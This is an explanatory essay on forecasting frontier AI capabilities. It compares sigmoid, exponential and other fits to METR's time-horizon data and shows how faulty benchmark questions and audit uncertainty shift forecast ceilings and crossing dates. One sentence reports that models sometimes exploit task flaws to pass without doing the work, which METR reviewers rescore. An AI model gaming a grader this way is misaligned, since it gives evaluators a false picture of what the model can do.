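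METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the time-horizon trend. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Early benchmark scores leave the ceiling weakly identifiable for the same reason, but their maximum of 1 limits the error in the estimate.

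### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted the curve that METR had avoided. They took the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, another name for the logistic S-curve, to their horizons:

h = γ·σ(δ1·date + δ2)

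The plateau is γ, and the curve rises fastest at its inflection point, where h is half of γ. The fitted inflection date is June 6, 2025. METR's horizons for the leading models on either side of that date were 1 hour 32 minutes (OpenAI's o3, April) and 1 hour 50 minutes (xAI's Grok 4, July). Doubling those values implies a plateau of roughly three to four hours.

The sigmoid came much closer to the 15 horizons than METR's exponential did. If the horizons are in minutes, as their size suggests, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. But the researchers note that the comparison is unfair, because they minimised errors in the horizon itself and METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Their method gives most of the weight to the newest models, so a few of these largely determine the plateau. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10 percent is an error of 12 minutes,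 while predicting zero for a model with a three-second horizon is an error of only three seconds.

The choice of scale also affects whether a curve has an inflection point. The logarithm of a sigmoid has none, because its slope decreases from the start. By the time a sigmoid reaches its midpoint, its doubling time is twice what it was at the beginning. In METR's measurements, the doubling time instead fell from seven months over the long run to roughly four months among recent models.

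The scale in hours is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth in the horizon could slow just beyond 30 minutes even if the underlying ability kept improving steadily. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so growth that is exponential on one measure may not be exponential on another. A true plateau is less affected by the choice of scale, because when a horizon stops growing in hours, its logarithm stops growing too.

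The three researchers also fitted a second model, in which the horizon is the product of a base model's ability and its reasoning ability. Each factor follows its own sigmoid, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Both factors level off, so their product must too. The researchers acknowledge that the model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely that is.

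They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. But both versions also make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods.

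### What later models did

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that the next model released after the analysis overshot the fitted curve. The essay compares the fit to years of official forecasts that solar installations were about to level off. It argues that all exponential growth must end eventually, but rarely at the moment when someone fits a curve.

METR's measurements support the reply. Evidence against a plateau of three to four hours was available before the preprint appeared in February 2026. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its list in December 2025, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. The preprint's 15 models do not include it.

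Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is above the implied plateau. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

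METR has since added longer tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour work week is at least ten times the plateau the sigmoid implies.

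Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so the exact figure is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 still leaves 17 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

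The simple exponential forecast was also wrong, in the opposite direction. In January, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her own median to 24 hours and put only a 20 percent chance on more than about 40 hours. The reported horizon of one work week is about twice what the long-run trend implied.

The results also apply only to the kind of task METR measures. Faisal reports that models still did worse than people on tasks requiring judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Performance on those tasks could level off, or start improving later, without any change in the trend for software tasks.

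### Four growth curves that fit the same data

Refuting one sigmoid does not show that the trend will stay exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the growth of AI ability, using a Bayesian version of item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, which tends to rise with the logarithm of the time humans take but can differ between tasks of the same length. Each AI model has an ability that depends on its release date. The four shapes are a straight line (which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

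All four fitted about equally well. The author compared them by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, using the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. The scores differed by at most about 6 points. Yet the curves give very different dates for a horizon of one month or 125 years, as the mean forecasts and 95 percent intervals show:

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
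|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the comparison used only recent models, and that data going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores then differed by at most about 3 points. None of the curves closely matched the change of pace around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

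This supports the three researchers' modest claim that a good exponential fit is weak evidence about the distant future, because a curve that levels off can fit past data equally well. It does not support their stronger claim, because exponential growth fitted the data just as well. The power law could have shown either acceleration or growth slower than exponential, and acceleration fitted better.

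The S-curve in the reanalysis has also remained consistent with the data for longer than the one with its midpoint in June 2025. It levels off below one month, and horizons have so far reached a work week. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach one month in about the summer of 2027. That would rule out this plateau too, but not a higher one.

A forecaster who argues for a particular plateau therefore needs evidence about what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 based on the share of computation that companies already devote to reinforcement learning. People can check such an argument against spending and training methods, though the predicted date may still be wrong.

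For someone without such evidence, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In a common version, the chance that a trend of T years lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). If the AI trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, it has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more and a 22 percent chance of ending sooner.

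The Lindy's law estimate depends heavily on the trend's starting date. If the trend last changed when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, its age T is about two years, and the chance of another change within two years is about half. That change could also be an acceleration. Lindy's law is a reason to doubt confident predictions of an imminent plateau, but it doesn't show where the plateau will be.

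### How many steps ahead a model can look

Some training runs are also scored on a measure with no maximum. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to pick the next step in a proof without writing out intermediate reasoning. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell which next step is correct. If only one step is possible, the lookahead is 1, however long the proof. A computer generates the problems, so lookahead has no maximum.

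The training began with easy problems. Whenever a model answered 98 percent of recent examples correctly, the researchers raised the maximum lookahead. They then fitted a curve that levels off to the lookahead L reached after an amount of training computation C:

L = L_max·(1 − exp(−(C/C0)^k))

L_max is the fitted ceiling, and C0 and k determine how quickly the model approaches it. The ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 for three Pythia models of increasing size, and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from another family.

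Huang and colleagues compared this curve with a power law, which never levels off. The table gives the lookahead each fitted equation implies for two of the models. One PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations.

| Training computation (million PFLOPs) | Qwen3-0.6B, curve with ceiling | Qwen3-0.6B, power law | Pythia-1.4B, curve with ceiling | Pythia-1.4B, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
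| 0.1 | 90 | 92 | 35 | 34 |
| 1 | 222 | 225 | 60 | 57 |
| 5 | 304 | 422 | 74 | 83 |
| 10 | 318 | 553 | 78 | 97 |

Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 75 after about 5 million PFLOPs, which matches the curve that levels off, not the power law. By then it had covered 91 percent of the distance to its fitted ceiling, and the last five steps took about 42 percent of the computation. For Qwen3-0.6B, the two curves stay within about 5 steps of each other between 0.1 and 1 million PFLOPs but differ by more than 200 steps at 10 million.

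A test on held-out data gave a similar result. Huang and colleagues fitted the first 70 percent of each run and predicted the rest. The curve with a ceiling had a typical error of 0.7 steps for Pythia-1.4B and 17 steps for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 16 and 24 steps for the power law.

They also computed bootstrap intervals by refitting the curve to resampled data, and found that the order of the ceilings was robust. The values can still be uncertain. The level a model has already reached gives a solid lower limit on its ceiling, but the upper limit is much less certain if the run ended far from its plateau. For example, the largest Pythia model had reached 133, only 57 percent of its fitted ceiling of 235.

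Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one model trained in one way. Qwen3-0.6B had a fitted ceiling of 324 when training started from the released model, but about 120 when it started from random weights. The size of the increases in difficulty also mattered. The same model stalled at a lookahead of 128 when the researchers raised the maximum by 64 at a time, but reached 256 when they raised it by 8. Someone who saw only the first run might have taken 128 for the model's limit.

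### How broken tasks lower a time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum, but the success rates used to calculate it cannot exceed 1. METR's curve for each model approaches 1 on very short tasks. If some long tasks are broken, even a perfect system will fail them, and those failures will count as a lack of ability in the fit.

Suppose an invented test has equal numbers of tasks that take people 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and one in five of the tasks of 8 hours or more is broken. On valid tasks, success falls with task length at the rate implied by GPT-5's two horizons. Fitting METR's curve to the expected results by maximum likelihood gives:

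| True horizon on valid tasks | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 32 hours | 18 hours |
| Unlimited | 76 hours |

The broken tasks hardly affect the weakest model, which would fail most long tasks anyway, but they cut the horizon of the 32-hour model almost in half. The true horizon grows fourfold at each of the first two steps, while the fitted one grows 3.3-fold and then 2.8-fold, so steady exponential growth appears to slow down. A system that solved every valid task would get a horizon of 76 hours, so the test does have a ceiling, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a plateau in progress.

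Horizons at higher success rates are even more vulnerable to broken tasks. If 2 percent of short tasks are broken, no system can succeed on 99 percent of them. This is one reason METR gives for not reporting a 99 percent horizon. Grading errors can also raise a horizon, when a model exploits a flaw in a task to pass without doing the work. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them.

Audits can find broken tasks, and METR removed some flawed ones when it revised its test in January 2026. METR (2026) also expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. A person who finishes a task under the same conditions as the AI shows that the task can be done, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

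## Carrying uncertainty about the ceiling into the forecast

For a benchmark with a maximum score, audits and existing scores usually narrow the ceiling d to a range. A forecaster can handle the remaining uncertainty in several ways.

| Treatment of d | What it assumes | How it fails | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | Every question is valid | Predicts scores that no system can reach | None beyond the trend |
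| Fixed at an audited value | The audit found the true error rate | Hides the audit's own error | One audit |
| Estimated freely | The chosen S-curve has the right shape | Mistakes a pause for a limit, or exceeds 1 | Many scores near the plateau |
| Estimated within bounds | The true ceiling is inside the bounds | The estimate lands on a bound | Nearly as many scores, and a reason for the bounds |
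| Given a prior and averaged over | The prior is realistic | Repeats the prior's mistakes while scores are low | An audit, or audits of similar tests |

The worked example on crossing dates used an invented benchmark with a true ceiling of 0.90 and five scores from 0.04 to 0.45. With the ceiling fixed at 1, the forecast date for a published score of 0.90 was 1.63 years after the last score, although the benchmark would never reach that score.

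Fitting the ceiling as a free parameter to these scores would not give a useful estimate. If each score came from 300 questions, the standard error of the estimated ceiling would be about 0.5.

### When a fitted ceiling can work

Free or bounded estimates of the ceiling do better in training runs, where researchers can test the same model dozens of times. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-curve to about 75 scores from roughly the first half of the run, each based on 16 attempts at 1,000 problems. To keep the fit stable, they tried only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. The best fit put the ceiling at 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. Across three separate runs, the estimates varied by at most 0.015 in either direction.

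The estimated ceiling depended on the shape of the curve even with this much data. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law with a free ceiling to the same scores and got a ceiling of 1.0. When they left out more of the early scores, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

A bound on the ceiling can also hide a failed estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted S-curves to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, with the ceiling capped at 1. For the run trained only on mathematics, the estimated ceilings for two of the five benchmarks were exactly 1. For the run trained on mathematics and code, the estimated ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 with computation measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with it measured in training steps, even though the model and its scores were the same in both fits.

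A common check is to drop some of the data and refit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) did this, and the fitted ceiling moved by only 1.1 percent. That shows the estimate is stable, but every refit uses the same curve and could be wrong in the same way. The paper notes that nobody can observe the true ceiling and treats the fit as a supplement to long runs.

A prior on the ceiling helps only to the extent that it contains real information. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) simulated an S-curve with a true ceiling of 1 and drew five noisy points from its early part, the last at 27 percent of the ceiling. Their prior made every ceiling from 0 to 2 equally likely. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they fixed the growth rate at its true value. This suggests that a growth rate estimated from other benchmarks could help.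 But the prior's mean was also 1, so a forecaster with no data could have used it and got the right answer.

On a real benchmark, a similarly neutral prior can imply a fairly strong assumption. If the best score so far is 0.45 and every ceiling from 0.45 to 1 is equally likely, the average ceiling is 0.725, which implies that more than a quarter of the questions are faulty.

A narrower range risks excluding the true ceiling. Stata News' *In the spotlight* (2016) estimates a common ceiling for nine mathematics and science questions answered by 800 students, using a uniform prior from 0.8 to 1. The estimate is 0.96, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 0.99. That prior is reasonable for a school exam, but it would have excluded 0.57, the audited ceiling of the original FrontierMath.

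### From an audit to a range of dates

An audit provides a better prior. Suppose experts check 60 randomly chosen questions on the invented benchmark and find that 4 are faulty. Before the audit, the forecaster considers every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is a Beta(1, 1) distribution. Adding the 4 faulty questions to the first parameter and the 56 sound ones to the second gives Beta(5, 57), with a mean of 5/62, or about 8 percent.

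If the ceiling is 1 − e, the trend never crosses a raw threshold of 0.90 when the error rate e exceeds 10 percent. If e follows a Beta(5, 57) distribution, the probability of this is 26 percent, which equals the chance of at most 4 successes in 61 independent trials that each succeed 10 percent of the time.

To carry this into the forecast, the forecaster repeats these steps several thousand times:

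1. Draw an error rate e from Beta(5, 57) and set d = 1 − e.
2. Refit the slope and midpoint to the five scores with the ceiling fixed at that d.
3. Record the date at which the refitted curve crosses the threshold, or "never" if d is not above it.

The table shows the results at five percentiles of the error rate.

| Percentile | Ceiling | Published score of 0.90 | 90% of valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
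| 5th | 0.967 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| 25th | 0.944 | 2.09 | 1.54 |
| 50th | 0.924 | 2.47 | 1.51 |
| 75th | 0.899 | Never | 1.46 |
| 95th | 0.856 | Never | 1.38 |

The forecaster would report a 26 percent chance that no system ever reaches a published score of 0.90, a median date of 2.47, and a 5 percent chance of a date before 1.85. A mean date would be meaningless, because a quarter of the draws have no date. Fixing the ceiling at 1 gives a forecast of 1.63, which is earlier than any date in the draws.

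Fixing the ceiling at a single audited value would hide most of this uncertainty. The share of errors in the audit, 4/60, gives a ceiling of 0.933 and a date of 2.26. The mean of the Beta distribution gives a ceiling of 0.919 and a date of 2.60. Both ceilings are sensible summaries of the same audit, but their dates are four months apart, and neither date reflects the possibility that the crossing may never happen.

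The dates for solving 90 percent of the valid questions vary much less. The middle 90 percent of these dates span only two and a half months and include the true date of 1.46.

Refitting in step 2 is essential because the slope and midpoint change with the ceiling. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the equivalent point about training loss, which falls toward a floor. Its example forecast band holds the floor fixed, but it notes that estimating the floor would add uncertainty tied to the curve's other parameters.

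The procedure leaves out some uncertainty. The five scores have sampling errors, so a fuller version would draw a new set of scores each time. It would also give more weight to ceilings whose curves fit the scores well, though with scores this low the weights would be nearly equal. The step from e to d does not count matches with faulty keys. Counting them would raise the ceilings and make "never" less likely.

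### Allowing for errors that reviewers miss

Beta(5, 57) describes the share of questions that reviewers would flag, which equals the error rate only if they catch every error. FrontierMath's early reviewers caught at most about half of the faulty problems. To allow for missed errors, the forecaster can also draw s, the share of errors that reviewers catch, each time and divide the flagged share by s. The table compares perfect reviewers (s = 1) with reviewers whose s is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.

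| | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 50–100% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 8% | 11% |
| Ceiling, middle 90% of draws | 0.86–0.97 | 0.79–0.96 |
| Chance of never scoring 0.90 | 26% | 52% |
| Median date for a score of 0.90 | 2.47 | Never |
| Date for 90% of valid questions, middle 90% of draws | 1.38–1.58 | 1.24–1.57 |

The most likely outcome for the published score changes from a date to "never". The forecast for ability becomes less precise and moves slightly earlier.

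A larger audit helps much less when reviewers may miss errors. Suppose the experts checked 240 questions and found 16 errors, the same share as before. The chance of never scoring 0.90 would fall from 26 to 5 percent if reviewers caught every error, but only from 52 to 41 percent if they might miss up to half. Showing that the original reviewers catch at least 90 percent of errors would lower that 52 percent to 30 percent with only the original 60 questions. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore do better to have two people check each question independently than to check more questions once.

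### Tests on held-out models

Researchers can test a treatment of the ceiling by fitting curves to small models and predicting the scores of larger ones. The clearest comparison comes from image recognition. Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, studied two kinds of model, CLIP and MaMMUT, that learn from images paired with text. They modelled the error rate on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, as

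error = A·(C + B)^(−α) + E

where C is the training computation and A, B and α are fitted constants. The ceiling is 1 − E. They fitted the curve once with E free and once without E, which fixes the ceiling at 1. Each time they used only models below a cutoff in computation and predicted the ones above it. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

| Models and cutoff | Free ceiling | Ceiling of 1 |
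|---|---|---|
| CLIP, lower cutoff | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| CLIP, higher cutoff | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| MaMMUT, lower cutoff | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| MaMMUT, higher cutoff | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The curve with a free ceiling predicted more accurately in every test. With the ceiling fixed at 1, every prediction was too high, as the rule for raw scores implies, and the stated uncertainty was far too small. For example, the largest MaMMUT model scored 79.4 percent. With the lower cutoff, the fixed-ceiling curve predicted 82.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 82.2 to 82.8, while the free-ceiling curve predicted 79.7 percent, with an interval from 78.7 to 80.7.

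The fitted ceilings varied with the model and the learning rate schedule even though the test stayed the same, so they did not measure the ceiling of ImageNet itself. They were 0.889 for CLIP and 0.924 for MaMMUT, but became 0.879 and 0.802 when Nezhurina and colleagues changed how the learning rate varied during training. The team's best MaMMUT model scored 0.803, just above the lowest of these ceilings. Fitting the ceiling as a free parameter can therefore improve a forecast a few steps ahead by letting the curve bend, but it does not show how many questions are valid.

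*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a less clear result for language models. It compares a simple curve with a ceiling of 1 to a more flexible curve with a free ceiling, using both to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for fitting. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points for the simple curve and 2.5 for the flexible one, but each did better on six benchmarks. The flexible curve had six parameters and the simple curve two, so the flexible curve's larger error may not be due to its free ceiling. The paper also offers a version of the simple curve with a lower ceiling, to allow for mislabelled questions.

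van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on the other end of the curve, where small models score close to zero and show no trend. They made each problem easier by giving the model help, such as part of a worked solution, and varied the amount of help H. They then fitted one law to the small models at every level of help:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3))

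C is the logarithm of the model's training computation or size, A is the ceiling, left as a free parameter, and F and L let accuracy stay flat until the models start to succeed. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for larger models without help. The baseline was a plain logistic curve from 0 to 1, fitted to the same small models' unaided scores.

Across GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME mathematics competition, the median error was 4.3 percentage points for the hinted law and 21 for the baseline. Using only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the baseline predicted that the largest would score almost 100 percent on AIME, but it scored 12 percent. The hinted forecast missed by 3 points. In another family, the hinted law predicted the target model's GSM8K score of 25.9 percent to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the target's computation. The baseline's prediction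 was 13 points too low.

These results are weak evidence about whether freeing the ceiling helped. The hinted law had a free ceiling, but it also had much more data, and the extra data can explain the improvement. The target scores were also too low to test a ceiling. At a score of 26 percent, lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.9 changes the prediction by less than 1 point if the early trend stays the same. In one variant, a stronger model helps choose each word, so A mainly reflects how well that stronger model does.

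All three studies extrapolate across computation or model size within one family. A forecaster of crossing dates extrapolates across companies and training methods, which change over time. Pimpale and colleagues backtested forecasts by release date, but fixed the ceiling at 1 in every method. Most of the evidence for a free ceiling therefore comes from much more orderly conditions than those in which people forecast dangerous capabilities.

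### Making thresholds less sensitive to the ceiling

The easiest remedy is to publish the forecast under several ceilings, which takes only a few more fits and shows readers whether the choice of ceiling changes the result. But a reader who wants a late or early date can pick the ceiling that gives it. Attaching a probability to each ceiling, as in the audit example, makes this harder.

Whoever sets a threshold can also put it well below the likely ceiling. The table uses the same invented benchmark and audit.

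| Published score | Chance of never, perfect reviewers | Chance of never, reviewers catch 50–100% | Dates with perfect reviewers, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26% | 52% | 1.85 to never |
| 0.85 | 4% | 21% | 1.44 to 3.17 |
| 0.80 | Under 1% | 7% | 1.15 to 1.68 |
| 0.70 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 0.74 to 0.92 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 almost eliminates the risk that it never triggers and narrows the range of dates to about two months. But the trigger then comes more than seven months before systems can solve 90 percent of the valid questions, which is a serious drawback if the danger begins only at that level.

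Stating the threshold as a share of valid questions keeps it at the intended level of ability, but a company that wants to delay a trigger has a reason to dispute which questions are valid. The method for choosing the questions can also change what the test measures. Van Adrichem and colleagues cut Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 questions to 176, in part by keeping a question only if a leading model could produce a solution that an automated judge accepted. This removes most questions with wrong answer keys, but it also removes valid questions that the leading model can't solve, which are the ones that would reveal a new capability.

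Repairing the benchmark deals with the faults directly, but the old scores then no longer belong to the same trend as the new ones. If the evaluators saved every answer and only the key was wrong, they can rescore old models at almost no cost. If they changed the wording or the task, they have to run the old models again, and companies may have withdrawn some of them. Rerunning tests of agents can be expensive. van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model at a hacking simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs about $3,000 to $5,000. At those prices, ten attempts by each of ten models would cost $300,000 to $500,000.
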